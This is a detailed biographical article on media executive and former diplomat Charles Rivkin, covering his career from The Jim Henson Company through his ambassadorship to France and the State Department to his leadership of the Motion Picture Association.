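# Charles Rivkin: career from The Jim Henson Company to the Motion Picture Association

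## Who is Charles Rivkin, and how did he come to run the Muppets' company?

Charles Rivkin (born April 6, 1962) is an American media executive and former diplomat. Since 2017 he has run the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association that lobbies for the major US film studios and streaming services. He spent his first fifteen years out of business school at The Jim Henson Company, the home of the Muppets, and then headed the animation studio Wild Brain before President Obama appointed him ambassador to France.

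The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which dropped "of America" from its name in 2019, presses governments for production subsidies, copyright protection and access to foreign markets. It also runs the film ratings that American parents have used since 1968. It lists six members: Disney, Netflix, Amazon (through Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios), Sony Pictures, Universal and Skydance. The list is short partly because Paramount and Warner Bros. are now both part of Skydance. *Skydance Bosses Tease What's to Come After Paramount-WB Merger Closes* (Knapp, 2026) reported the completion of that merger in October 2026. One example of the MPA's daily work is a November 2026 letter asking lawmakers to pass a federal tax incentive for film production before the end of the year, described in *MPA Sends Joint Letter From 200 Film Orgs to Congress Urging Support* (Fuster, 2026). Rivkin also chairs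 the Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment, an anti-piracy coalition of media companies.

His posts, in order:

- 1988: joins the Henson company as a strategic planner
- 1991: chief operating officer
- 1995: president and chief operating officer
- 2000: president and chief executive
- 2003: gives up the chief executive's job and joins the Henson board
- 2005 to 2009: chief executive of Wild Brain
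- 2009 to 2013: US ambassador to France and Monaco
- February 2014 to January 2017: assistant secretary of state for economic and business affairs
- September 2017 to the present: chief executive of the MPA, and from December 2017 its chairman as well

### From Rennes to the Henson company

Charles Rivkin's father, William R. Rivkin, was ambassador to Luxembourg under Kennedy and to Senegal and The Gambia under Johnson. He died in 1967, when Charles was five. Charles spent his junior year of high school in Rennes, in Brittany. Rivkin (2009), in *Testimony of Charles H. Rivkin*, told the Senate that he had lived there with a French family and had also interned for Renault in Paris. He earned a bachelor's degree from Yale in 1984 and an MBA from Harvard in 1988, according to his State Department biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Charles H. Rivkin* (2015).

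LittleSis' online profile, *Charles Rivkin*, also lists a job as a corporate finance analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, without dates. He presumably held it between his two degrees, since Jim Henson, the puppeteer who created the Muppets, hired him straight out of Harvard.

Rivkin had been at the company for about two years when its founder, Jim Henson, died of a bacterial infection on May 16, 1990, at 53. Henson had agreed in August 1989 to sell Disney everything except the Sesame Street characters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jim Henson's Children Put Together a String of Big Deals*, published in the summer of 1992, the price was to be $100 million to $150 million in cash and stock. By December 1990 the deal had collapsed. Henson's five children, who inherited the company, sued Disney the following spring, but both sides soon dropped their lawsuits. The heirs faced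 estate taxes of roughly 55% of their inheritance. The company had also put off new projects for about eighteen months while the merger was pending.

In early 1991 Jim Henson's children chose Brian Henson as president, chief executive and chairman. He was 27, a puppeteer and director with one year of college, and he had never run a company. Rivkin, still in his twenties, became chief operating officer the same year. His Harvard MBA was clearly useful to a company with a first-time chief executive. Rivkin told the Los Angeles Times that the company was turning from a family business into "a professionally run business", and that its old budgeting had been "very rudimentary". The company then had 135 employees and no debt.

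Rivkin became president of The Jim Henson Company in 1995. Peschiutta noted in *Management Buyout of Henson Appears Likely* that he was the first person from outside the family to hold that title. Brian Henson remained chief executive until the company changed owners in 2000, so LittleSis is wrong to call Rivkin the "first chief executive" from outside the family.

### Why the family sold

The company the Hensons put up for sale owned much more than Kermit and Miss Piggy. The Jim Henson Company's own announcement, *Germany's EM.TV buys Henson for $680 million* (2000), listed more than 450 hours of programs, including *The Muppet Show*, *Fraggle Rock* and the newer series *Bear in the Big Blue House* and *Farscape*. The company also owned the Creature Shop, which built creatures and effects for other studios' films, and had stakes in several cable channels.

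Henson also held rights in the Sesame Street characters, though the announcement overstated them by calling the company their "exclusive rights holder". A year later, in Kidscreen's *EM.TV saga shakes up global kids biz* (2001), Rivkin said Henson owned the characters jointly with Sesame Workshop, the show's producer. By his account, the Workshop led the merchandising and paid Henson an annual fee, while Henson could veto some uses but could not exploit the characters on its own initiative.

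The business had grown under Brian Henson and Rivkin and come to depend much less on the Muppets. Variety's *Crisis buffets Muppets, who seek new home* (2001) estimated revenue at about $50 million in 1990, nearly all of it from Muppet projects, and at $100 million in 1999, more than three-quarters of it from other work. Rivkin would not confirm Variety's estimates, and the Los Angeles Times reported more than $200 million a year when the sale went through.

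The company's size was still the problem. Brian Henson explained in the Los Angeles Times' *German Firm to Buy Henson for $680 Million* that the big media groups, which owned the studios and the channels, wanted a share of Henson's programs in return for airtime and were paying lower fees. Henson's financing deals with ABC and Sony were about to expire, and its last two films and last prime-time series had failed. The family had always avoided debt, which left little money for marketing. At first it wanted only a minority investor, but Brian Henson told The New York Times in *For EM.TV, a Muppet mission accomplished* (2000) that he had come to doubt such partnerships because a part-owned company would never be its partner's priority. So the family decided to sell the whole company.

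The buyer was EM.TV & Merchandising, a Munich company that traded in the rights to children's programs. Thomas Haffa, a former typewriter salesman for IBM, had founded it in 1989. He took it public in 1997 on the Neuer Markt, Frankfurt's exchange for young growth companies, and its shares soared. On February 21, 2000, the two companies announced that EM.TV would pay $680 million, half in cash and half in its own shares. The Henson family would get about 6 million shares, roughly 5% of EM.TV. Brian Henson would stay on as chairman, and Rivkin would take over as chief executive.

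### Was it a billion-dollar sale?

Official biographies of Rivkin give a higher sale price than the announced $680 million, which Fortune (2026) was still using in January 2026. In the State Department text held by the U.S. House of Representatives, he "helped engineer" a sale "for nearly $1 billion", some $300 million more than the announced price. LittleSis rounds the price up to $1 billion, and Peschiutta wrote that EM.TV had paid more than that.

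The explanation is how the shares were valued. If 6 million shares made up $340 million of the price, each was valued at about $57. But EM.TV closed at $107.13 on the day of the announcement, according to The New York Times. At that price, the family's shares were worth $643 million and the whole package $983 million.

| Share price | Value of 6 million shares | With $340 million in cash |
|---|---|---|
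| About $57 (implied by the announced terms) | $340 million | $680 million |
| $107.13 (close on February 21, 2000) | $643 million | $983 million |
| $110 (high for the twelve months to January 2001) | $660 million | $1 billion |
| $5.66 (close on January 17, 2001) | $34 million | $374 million |

A rise in the share price therefore accounts for the gap almost exactly, but it must have happened before the announcement. The stock was already trading at 101 to 104 euros in the days just before, so the news itself added only a few percent. The Wall Street Journal's *Henson's future cloudy with EM.TV* (2001) reports that EM.TV had agreed to the $680 million several weeks before its bond offering in early February, which is probably why the earlier rise matters. If the two sides also fixed the number of shares then, and the stock was near $57, the numbers fit. That would also fit the odd wording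 of Henson's own announcement, which said the deal was "notionally valued at $680 million". The share price on the day they agreed the terms would settle the question.

"Nearly $1 billion" fairly describes the package's value on paper on one particular day. "More than $1 billion" is accurate only at the market's peak, if at all. The family took home neither amount. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the Hensons arranged to start selling in October 2000, after the stock had begun to collapse, and that all 6 million shares had been sold by New Year's Day. Their proceeds are not public, so $680 million remains the safer number.

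The claim that Rivkin "helped engineer" the sale is plausible, but his exact role is unclear. He was the company's second-in-command and attended the February 18 dinner in New York where the parties signed the contract around midnight. He and Brian Henson wrote to the staff to explain the sale, and in the announcement he called it "a perfect fit for everyone concerned". But the five Henson children owned the company and had the investment bank Allen & Company to advise them, and press reports from the time do not identify Rivkin as the negotiator.

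### Collapse and buyback

The fit between EM.TV and Henson did not last through 2000. In March, EM.TV paid $1.6 billion for half of Formula One motor racing. The deal also let the seller make EM.TV buy another quarter for about $1 billion, which EM.TV did not have. In May, it invited investors to the Austrian ski resort of Kitzbühel and showed them profit projections for the Henson unit. Henson's chief executive and chief financial officer were in the audience and were astonished, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. An investment banker had drawn up the numbers while trying to sell Henson, to show what a buyer might earn after cutting costs, and they were not forecasts.

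In October EM.TV cut its reported revenue for the first half of the year by about 5% and blamed Henson for supplying bad figures. The stock fell 32% in a day. Henson's chief financial officer, Linda Govreau, resigned and agreed to stay only after Haffa apologized. He then wrote to Henson's employees that their data was not at fault. On December 1 EM.TV warned that its pretax profit for 2000 would be about $23 million, down from its forecast of $272 million.

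EM.TV needed cash and began selling parts of Henson. That December it sold Sesame Workshop the rights to the Muppets that appear on *Sesame Street*, except Kermit. In 2001, Kidscreen and Variety both reported the price as $180 million, though Variety later wrote $160 million. The deal also gave the Workshop full control of the cable channel Noggin, in which Henson had held a stake.

Rivkin was running a subsidiary that its parent wanted to sell. "It has been a difficult two years," he told Peschiutta in 2002, complaining that the shortage of cash in Munich had kept Henson from operating normally. He also tried to buy the company. Variety reported in April 2001 that he wanted to arrange a management buyout and had approached several possible backers, though he would not say so on the record. Kidscreen's *Henson reigns supreme as the king of evergreen* named him as the leader of a management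 group bidding against Disney, Viacom and AOL Time Warner. By 2002, when EM.TV hoped to get about $200 million for the company, Peschiutta's sources thought the managers were the front-runners, but their bid failed.

The Henson children moved quickly and bought the company instead, in May 2003. The Hollywood Reporter's *"Enough was enough", Hensons began pursuit of company two weeks ago* (2003) described how Brian Henson, who had left the chairmanship a year earlier, led the family's bid just as EM.TV was about to sell to Sesame Workshop and Classic Media, a small rights-holding company. The price was $89 million, made up of $78 million in cash from the family and $11 million from the company's bank account that EM.TV would keep. The contract tied the final sum to the company's working capital, and EM.TV received $84 million when the sale closed that summer, according to Variety's *Henson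 sale closes at $84 million, $5 million less than expected* (2003).

The $84 million price is not directly comparable to the original $680 million, because the family got back a production company without the Sesame Street characters or the cable stakes. EM.TV had already raised about $200 million by selling pieces of Henson, according to The Washington Times. That sum and the $84 million cover most of the $340 million in cash EM.TV had promised in 2000. The rest of the original price was in EM.TV's own inflated shares.

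Rivkin credited the Henson family with the buyback. In his letter to the staff, he wrote that the five children had "concluded a deal to repurchase the Henson Company" and that he would be meeting Brian and Lisa Henson to hear their plans for it (Rivkin, 2003, *Rivkin responds to employees after Henson buyout*). Animation World Network's *Henson Heirs and Peter Schube To Head Jim Henson Co* reported that Brian and Lisa had become joint chief executives and that they and Schube, the new president, had taken over Rivkin's duties. Rivkin moved to the board. Brian Henson thanked him for "keeping the company stable" after Jim Henson's death and again during the EM.TV years.

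On February 17, 2004, The Walt Disney Company (2004) announced that it was buying the Muppets and *Bear in the Big Blue House*, fifteen years after its first attempt. Rivkin's part in this deal is less well documented than his part in the other two. The notice of his next job in Post Magazine (2005) credits him with helping the family both to buy back its characters and to resell them to Disney, but it reads like his new employer's announcement. Muppet Wiki, a fan site, also reports that he helped with the Disney negotiations. Brian Henson said in 2003 that Rivkin would work on "new strategic relationships" as a board member and that talks with several prospective partners were well advanced, which gives these accounts some indirect support. Rivkin probably did help, but how much is unknown.

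### Wild Brain

Some accounts say Rivkin joined Wild Brain in 2004, but Post Magazine reported the news on September 28, 2005, and LittleSis also gives 2005, so the later date is better supported. The Post Magazine notice described the Henson sale as worth "more than $1 billion in market value". The later State Department biography omits the qualification "in market value".

Wild Brain, a San Francisco studio founded in 1994, made animation for film, television and advertising. Rivkin wanted it to become a major computer animation studio and to make feature films. During his tenure it bought a majority stake in Kidrobot, a New York maker of limited-edition art toys with three shops of its own. DeMott reported in *Wild Brain Acquires Kidrobot* that the two companies planned to build television series, feature films and direct-to-video titles around the toys. This was roughly the reverse of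 Henson's business, where merchandise followed the shows.

The success came from *Yo Gabba Gabba!*, a children's television series on Nickelodeon and Noggin. Rivkin was one of its executive producers, and the biography published by the Motion Picture Association, his present employer, states that he won a BAFTA, the British academy's award, in that role. That claim would be worth checking against the academy's list of winners.

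The feature films probably did not reach cinemas while Rivkin was at Wildbrain. When he left in 2009, on his nomination as ambassador, Animation Magazine's *Diplomatic Promotion Shuffles Execs at Wildbrain* summed up the studio's work as *Yo Gabba Gabba!* (by then renewed for a third season), an animated version of *The Ricky Gervais Show* and a puppet series called *Teen Smithereen*, with no feature among them. Michael Polis, the marketing chief, who had also worked under Rivkin at Henson, succeeded him.

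DHX Media, a Canadian company, bought the studio in 2010 and later took its name, so today's WildBrain is the former DHX, not the company Rivkin ran. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the MPA's biography spells his old studio "WildBrain", as the Canadian company does.

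## What did he do as ambassador to France and at the State Department?

In *Being good at raising money doesn't make you a good diplomat*, Kralev attributes Rivkin's appointment as ambassador to France to the large amount of money he had raised for Barack Obama, not to any diplomatic skill. Rivkin did have other qualifications, including fluent French. He co-chaired Obama's 2008 finance campaign in California, and he was a delegate for John Kerry at the 2004 Democratic convention and for Obama at the 2008 one. American presidents have long given some embassies to noncareer ambassadors, who come from outside the professional diplomatic service, and many of these have been donors or fundraisers.

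Rivkin was a bundler for Obama's campaign, someone who collects contributions from many other people. The law then limited each donor to $2,300 per election, so raising half a million dollars took more than 200 maximum gifts. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that he had raised "at least $500,001", which looks like the bottom of a reporting range. Chicago magazine put his total above $800,000. The Hill's *Another Obama bundler named ambassador* reported that he raised more than $500,000 for the campaign and another $300,000 for the committee that paid for Obama's inauguration, which probably explains the difference.

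Obama's largest bundlers were far more likely than the others to get government posts. By October 2009 he had appointed 20 of the 47 people who had each raised more than $500,000, according to a USA Today analysis carried in ABC News' *Top Obama fundraisers get posts* (2009). About 34 of the roughly 550 other bundlers, or 6%, had received posts.

Rivkin's family has presented an award at the State Department every year since the late 1960s. The award is named after his father and goes to mid-level diplomats who show "constructive dissent". Rivkin told the Senate that Obama had once been a judge for it.

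The White House announced its choice of Rivkin as ambassador on May 27, 2009 (*President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts*, 2009). The Senate held a hearing on July 7 and confirmed him unanimously, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg swore him in on August 3, according to the U.S. Embassy in France's *U.S. Ambassador to France and Monaco*. Some sources therefore date his term from August. His mission formally began when he presented his credentials on October 2, 2009, according to the official record, the State Department's *Charles Hammerman Rivkin*. That record also lists him as "appointed" on June 1, but the embassy gives that as the date of his nomination, and it was five weeks before his hearing.

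At the hearing, Rivkin made three promises. He would defend open trade with France, which he put at more than $1.3 billion in transactions a day. He would use digital technology to reach young Europeans, which he thought his media background had prepared him to do. And he would use his experience as a chief executive to run a "large and complex embassy operation".

### Was he a good choice?

The Foreign Service Act of 1980 states that campaign contributions "should not be a factor" in choosing ambassadors, but the Center for Public Integrity observed that few administrations seem to have followed the rule. The pattern of postings suggests that money matters. Jett, who has studied these appointments, found that since 1960, 72% of ambassadors to the regions political appointees favor, chiefly Western Europe and the Caribbean, had come from outside the career service, compared with none of the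 more than 50 ambassadors to Central Asia. He thinks this is because big donors want a safe and pleasant country that their friends will recognize and visit.

Critics also doubt that fundraisers can do an ambassador's work. WHYY's *Obama's checkbook ambassadors* named Rivkin among those who had become ambassadors "in the absence of real qualifications". News Sniffer's *Appointing Political Friends to Be Ambassadors*, an archived press article that opens with Rivkin's career, objected that other democracies nearly always send professionals, who have spent years learning about the countries where they serve. The Foreign Service Journal (2013), the magazine of the diplomats' own association, noted that inspectors tended to give embassies run by bundlers and other large donors low marks for efficiency and morale.

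Obama's press secretary, Jay Carney, answered in 2014 that donating money neither guaranteed anyone a job nor disqualified them. That is true but does not explain why so many of the jobs in Western Europe went to fundraisers. A better defense of Rivkin's appointment is that he was unusually qualified for a fundraiser. Even the Foreign Policy Association's *Pay to Play*, which criticized the practice in 2009, put him in a "grey area" because of his international experience.

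Inspectors from the State Department's Office of Inspector General, who visit embassies and question the staff, reported on Paris in May 2012 and called Rivkin a "dynamic and visionary noncareer Ambassador". They credited him with expanding the embassy's public work through social media and appearances on French national television. In the office's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2012), they wrote that morale was good under Rivkin and his deputy and that the embassy worked closely with French officials. They also found the embassy's political and economic reporting relevant, timely and broad.

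The inspectors also criticized weak controls that had left the embassy's purchasing, payment vouchers and certification of payments open to abuse or error, and called for "immediate attention" to them. The embassy had not properly closed out its grants. The inspectors also asked it to decide whether four small regional posts, in Bordeaux, Lyon, Rennes and Toulouse, were still worth their cost now that the embassy could reach people online and had centralized many consular services.

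The weak controls are a little awkward for Rivkin, since he had told senators his business experience would help with management. But the same management section served two other American missions in Paris, and the inspectors thought it did a good job overall.

The inspectors' praise carries some weight because they were willing to be harsh. In the same six months, they reported that the ambassador in Nairobi ranked last among more than 80 mission chiefs for interpersonal relations, and that staff in Lisbon believed their ambassador was not fully complying with department rules. But they judged that most ambassadors were doing a good to excellent job, so a favorable report was not rare. Career staff in Paris also deserve some of the credit. The inspectors cited the political section's system for sharing information as a model. Under that system, junior officers took turns screening the incoming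 cables each morning.

Kralev wrote that Rivkin had received "rave reviews" from his employees as well as the auditors, and the Lowy Institute's *Diplomacy Isn't Just for the Diplomats* reported that he was widely thought to have done a good job. So the claim that he was unqualified looks wrong. The objection to appointing fundraisers as ambassadors still stands, because one success does not show that fundraising is a good way to find them.

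### The suburbs and the leaked cable

Rivkin's best-known work as ambassador was in the *banlieues*, the suburbs around French cities, many of them poor and home to families of North and West African descent. In April 2010 he brought the actor Samuel L. Jackson to meet young people in Bondy, outside Paris. Other guests at his events for young people included the musicians will.i.am and Herbie Hancock and the actor Jodie Foster. The World (2013) reported that the embassy also invited young leaders, activists and artists from minority communities to the ambassador's residence. In 2012 Rivkin created the Washburne Award for one French and one American company with good practices in diverse hiring.

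He told an interviewer that much of this was meant to dispel "mistruths" about the United States. The embassy also had a larger aim, which it explained to Washington in a confidential cable on January 19, 2010. WikiLeaks later obtained the cable, and Scoop's *Embassy Paris* (2010) reproduces the text. Embassy staff usually draft such messages, so the wording may not be Rivkin's, but he classified this one himself.

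The embassy argued that helping French minorities was in the American interest. Few members of minorities held power in France. Of the 577 deputies in the National Assembly, the embassy counted one black member from mainland France and none of Muslim or Arab descent, although it put that group at about 10% of the population. None of France's roughly 180 ambassadors was black. The embassy warned that if this continued, France could become more divided and inward-looking, "and consequently a less capable ally". Excluded groups might also become alienated, which would make it harder to fight violent extremists.

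The cable lists seven tactics:

- raise equal opportunity in speeches and in private meetings with French leaders
- bring American minority leaders to France, and mix the guests at embassy events
- reach young people through new media, competitions and visiting Americans
- support moderate voices, partly through two websites for young French-speaking Muslims
- share American methods with young politicians, schools and civil society groups
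- study how French institutions may keep minorities out of high office
- set up a working group in the embassy to coordinate all this and judge the results

Jackson's visit three months later closely fits the third tactic. Under the plan, the embassy would also "support, train, and engage" media and political activists who shared American values. It would continue working with museums and educators to change how French schools taught history, so that lessons covered the role of minorities. The embassy counted a fall in support for xenophobic political parties as one measure of success, though it admitted that it could never claim credit for such a change.

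French reactions to the policy varied by group. The World found that it was very well received in the immigrant suburbs generally. Nordine Nabili, the editor of a minority-run news outlet that Rivkin and Jackson visited, told The World that he was "a fervent supporter of this approach". He said he had no particular love for Americans, but that a two-hour visit by the ambassador of the most important power was "validating" for the young people there.

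The Christian Science Monitor's *In France, US advocacy for Muslim rights raises more than a few hackles* reported in February 2011 that the leak had caused irritation elsewhere. French republican doctrine treats citizens as individuals, and under it politics organized around ethnic or religious communities, called *communautarisme*, is suspect. The embassy described this doctrine and secularism as "two sacred cows" and intended to challenge French leaders about both. Many people will see an ally's embassy as interfering when it hopes to influence the school curriculum and the fortunes of political parties, even if its goal is equality.

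It is hard to say whether the program worked. Nabili's account is good evidence that it won goodwill, at least among the people it reached, but the number of minority leaders in France depends on much larger forces than an American embassy.

### Exports and surveillance

Rivkin's trade work drew less attention. The inspectors noted a new emphasis in Paris on helping American companies sell to France and on showcasing American green technology. This was national policy under Obama's National Export Initiative, which aimed to double American exports by 2015. For Singapore, the inspectors cited a 41% rise in American exports since 2009. Their summary on Paris has no comparable figure, so it is evidence that Rivkin promoted exports but not that he increased them.

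The most serious public dispute of his term came at the end. On October 21, 2013, the newspaper Le Monde reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had collected data on about 70 million French phone communications in 30 days. The report used documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. Foreign Minister Laurent Fabius summoned Rivkin the same day to demand an explanation, and Obama called President François Hollande.

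American officials disputed the story. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress eight days later that European intelligence services had gathered much of the data themselves and shared it with the agency. An ambassador in this position mainly receives the complaint and passes it on, so the episode is weak evidence of Rivkin's ability. He left Paris on November 20 for a job in Washington that Obama had already chosen him for.

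### The economic bureau

Rivkin became assistant secretary of state for economic and business affairs on February 13, 2014, a day after the Senate confirmed him. Some biographies date his start to April, when Secretary of State John Kerry held a public swearing-in ceremony.

The bureau handles the economic side of foreign policy, including trade and investment treaties, sanctions, transport, telecommunications, international finance and intellectual property, according to the official biography held by the U.S. House of Representatives. Rivkin also guided the department's 1,600 economic officers around the world, and his bureau was the department's main link to American business. He led regular economic talks with other governments, including Turkey, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2016 he went to Ramallah for the first US-Palestinian economic dialogue since 2004.

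The bureau is less powerful than the biography suggests, because it shares almost all of these subjects with other agencies. The US Trade Representative leads most trade negotiations, and the Treasury administers most sanctions. The State Department often weighs the diplomatic consequences and tries to persuade other governments to cooperate. It has a larger role in aviation, where it leads the negotiations over which routes foreign and American airlines may fly.

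The clearest example is the arrangement with Cuba to restore scheduled airline service, which had stopped more than 50 years earlier. American and Cuban officials negotiated it after Obama and Raúl Castro agreed in December 2014 to restore relations. Until scheduled service resumed, Americans could fly there directly only on charter flights. Rivkin and Anthony Foxx, the secretary of transportation, signed the arrangement in Havana on February 16, 2016. Adel Yzquierdo, Cuba's transport minister, and Ramón Martínez, the head of its civil aviation institute, signed for Cuba. Some accounts wrongly date the signing to March 2016.

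The arrangement Rivkin signed allowed American airlines up to 110 scheduled round trips a day to Cuba, with 20 to Havana and 10 to each of the country's nine other international airports. Charter flights could continue in addition. The policy also needed the Departments of Transportation and the Treasury to take effect. The Department of Transportation chose the airlines for the routes over the following months, and JetBlue flew the first scheduled service, from Fort Lauderdale to Santa Clara, on August 31. The US embargo remained, so Americans still could not legally visit Cuba as tourists and needed an approved reason for the trip, such as a family visit or journalism.

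### Copyright and digital trade

Intellectual property was the part of the bureau's work closest to Rivkin's next job, but there is little public evidence of what he personally did about it. The best-documented item is from his time in Paris, when his embassy sent Washington its contribution to the Special 301 review on February 26, 2010. In this review, the US Trade Representative lists countries that it thinks protect American patents, copyrights and trademarks poorly. KEI, a group critical of strict intellectual property rules, published the cable and objected to the embassy's support for the drug industry's efforts to expand in France. Every large embassy takes part in the review, so the cable is not evidence that Rivkin took a special interest in the subject.

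The largest copyright negotiation of his Washington years was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement with long chapters on intellectual property and electronic commerce. The Trade Representative's office negotiated it, and Congress never approved it. Rivkin's bureau supported such talks, and he would have learned how governments bargain over copyright, but no major copyright agreement is identifiably his work. He left the department on January 25, 2017, five days after Donald Trump took office.

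## How has he led the Motion Picture Association since 2017?

Three months after Rivkin left the State Department, the studios chose him to succeed Chris Dodd, a former Democratic senator from Connecticut who had run the MPA since 2011. The Los Angeles Times reported that the parting was mutual and that Dodd, who was about to turn 73, was ready to retire. But only two years earlier he had extended his contract through 2018, and some studio executives were unhappy with his performance.

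Dodd had suffered two public setbacks. In 2012, Google and other internet companies defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill the studios badly wanted. In 2014, hackers broke into Sony Pictures and released its private documents. Dodd tried to get the other studios to sign a letter of solidarity, but many executives balked, and Sony's studio chief threatened to leave the association.

The studios' disagreements were probably a bigger problem than Dodd. They had different corporate owners with different interests, and they disagreed about how soon films should be available at home after their cinema release. According to CEO Update's *Former ambassador Rivkin to replace Dodd at MPAA by year end*, the association could not take a public position on policy unless all six members agreed. Some members also questioned the cost of running the association, which had 216 employees and $74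 million in revenue.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Rivkin was well regarded for his Washington connections and his knowledge of the entertainment business. His years in economic diplomacy also suited the studios' plans. Dodd told The Washington Post that if studio heads were asked for their main goals, they would answer "China, China and China". The studios hired an Obama appointee when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, so they seem to have cared more about his experience than his party.

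Rivkin became chief executive on September 5, 2017, and chairman on December 6. The MPA often counts his leadership from January 2018, probably because his first three-year term began then. The Motion Picture Association (2020) announced his second term that November, about six weeks before it started. The Motion Picture Association (2024) announced his third on January 17, 2024, about two weeks after the second should have ended.

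The third term should therefore run out at the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no public news of a renewal or a successor. This is only weak evidence that he is leaving, since the last announcement came late too.

### From six studios to six companies

The MPA had six members when Rivkin arrived and has six now, but only Disney, Sony and Universal have belonged throughout as separate members.

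- 2017: Disney, 20th Century Fox, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros.
- January 2019: Netflix joins
- March 2019: Disney buys Fox's film studio, which leaves six members
- October 2024: Amazon joins through Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, making seven
- October 2026: Paramount and Warner Bros. merge into Skydance, leaving six

The MPA credits Rivkin with recruiting Netflix. Amazon was a less surprising recruit. IBC, which covers the broadcasting industry, noted that Amazon had sat on the governing board of the MPA's anti-piracy coalition since 2017, and that MGM, the studio Amazon had since bought, was an MPA member from 1928 until 2005.

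Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, valued the Skydance merger at nearly $111 billion including debt. Warner had first agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix, but Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer. Two MPA members were therefore bidding for a third, and the association could hardly have taken a side under a rule of unanimity.

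The merger probably reduces the MPA's income, unless Skydance pays as much in dues as its two predecessors did combined. But if the unanimity rule still applies, Rivkin has one fewer company to persuade.

The arrival of the streaming companies mattered more, because it changed what the MPA could argue for. With Amazon as a member, the MPA finds it harder to present itself as Hollywood defending its work against Silicon Valley, as it did over SOPA. It is also hard for the MPA to campaign for long exclusive cinema runs when Netflix releases most of its films online.

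In return, the MPA gained a new cause in opposing the regulation of streaming. Governments have considered making streaming services pay levies, carry quotas of local programs or contribute to the cost of internet networks. These proposals threaten Netflix and Amazon most directly, but the older studios now have streaming services too, so all of them can agree to oppose the proposals. In the United States, Rivkin helped organize the Streaming Innovation Alliance, which lobbies on federal and state rules. By early 2024, the MPA was also working on streaming policy in Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

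### Piracy

The MPA fights piracy mainly through the Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment (ACE). ACE started in June 2017, before Rivkin took over, but he has chaired it during most of its growth. It had about 30 members at its launch, 35 in November 2020 and almost 60 by January 2024.

ACE investigates pirate services and sues the operators, presses them to shut down or brings the evidence to the police. One of its first targets was TickBox, an American company that sold a device for streaming pirated films on a television. ACE's members sued in October 2017, and the company agreed the following year to pay $25 million. Many of the largest operations are abroad, where ACE depends on local police. Spain's national police gave Rivkin a merit cross for this work, according to the Motion Picture Association.

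Some pirates operate from countries where the police will not act. In April 2024, in his annual CinemaCon speech to cinema owners in Las Vegas, Rivkin announced that the MPA would work with Congress on a site-blocking law. Under such a law, a studio would ask a federal court to find that a foreign website is devoted to piracy, and the court could then order American internet providers to block access to it. The site would remain online, but most Americans would be unable to open it without a workaround.

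Rivkin argued that about 60 countries already blocked piracy sites without the disasters that SOPA's opponents had predicted. His main example was FMovies, a streaming site with more than 160 million visits a month, about a third of them from the United States. Four months later, ACE announced that police in Vietnam had shut FMovies down. The shutdown was a success for ACE but slightly awkward for the campaign, since it happened without a blocking law. However, the site had been running for years by then.

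Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have opposed site blocking since the SOPA fight. They have several objections:

- Blocking can hit lawful websites, because thousands of sites may share one numerical internet address.
- The operator of a foreign site will rarely appear in court, so the judge may hear only the studio's side.
- Once providers have the machinery for blocking, governments may want to use it on other speech.
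- Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

Site blocking can cut off lawful sites. In 2004, a federal judge struck down a Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to block child pornography. In blocking fewer than 400 offending sites, providers had also cut off more than a million innocent ones. A modern law could reduce this risk if it ordered providers to block site names instead of shared addresses and made it easy for a wrongly blocked site to complain.

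The objection that users will get around the blocks is weaker, because many will not bother. Economists studying Britain found that blocking one large site in 2012 did little to increase legal viewing, because people went to other pirate sites. When courts ordered blocks on 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, visits to legal streaming services rose. The researchers' program at Carnegie Mellon University received funding from the MPA, which is a reason for some caution, though they also published the unfavorable 2012 result.

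Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had been a leading opponent of SOPA, introduced a site-blocking bill in January 2025, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced another that summer. Neither became law that year, but Lofgren's change of position suggests that political opinion has shifted toward Rivkin's view since 2012.

### Production incentives

Rivkin's largest current campaign is for production incentives, the tax credits and similar subsidies that governments offer to attract filming. The MPA said it had worked with local coalitions in 2023 to secure almost $8 billion in new budgets for these incentives across the United States. It said this was "creating thousands of middle-class jobs and pumping millions of dollars into local economies", which is a small benefit relative to $8 billion.

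More than 35 states now offer incentives, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about the bipartisan push* (2026). California raised its yearly incentive budget from $330 million to $750 million in 2025, with a base credit of 35% for most projects. In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Applauds Gov. Newsom and State Lawmakers* (2025), Rivkin called the program "a direct investment in the local workers, small businesses, and communities" that depend on entertainment.

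The United States has never had a national film tax credit, but Section 181 of the tax code let producers deduct some of their costs immediately instead of over several years. A deduction is worth less to studios than a credit because it reduces their taxable income rather than the tax itself. In the *MPA Statement on U.S. Senate and House Introduction of CREATE Act* (2025), Rivkin supported a bill to extend and strengthen Section 181.

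President Trump had twice threatened a 100% tariff on films made abroad. On August 31, 2026, he instead called on Congress to approve a federal production incentive "immediately". In a reply published the same day by the Motion Picture Association (2026), Rivkin applauded the president and called a federal incentive "a landmark step".

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act on September 24, and four members of each party introduced it in the House. Winslow (2026) reported in *MPA, Unions Back `Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act'* that it would create a 20% base credit for film, television and visual effects projects made in the United States. The credit was expected to cover cast and crew pay and add to state incentives. If a wage in California qualified in full for both the federal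 and state base credits, taxpayers would cover 55% of it.

The bill was gaining support in November. Manfredi (2026), in *Federal Film Tax Incentive Momentum Grows With Over 60 New Co-Sponsors*, counted more than 60 new co-sponsors across the two chambers. The MPA's year-end deadline matters because unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January.

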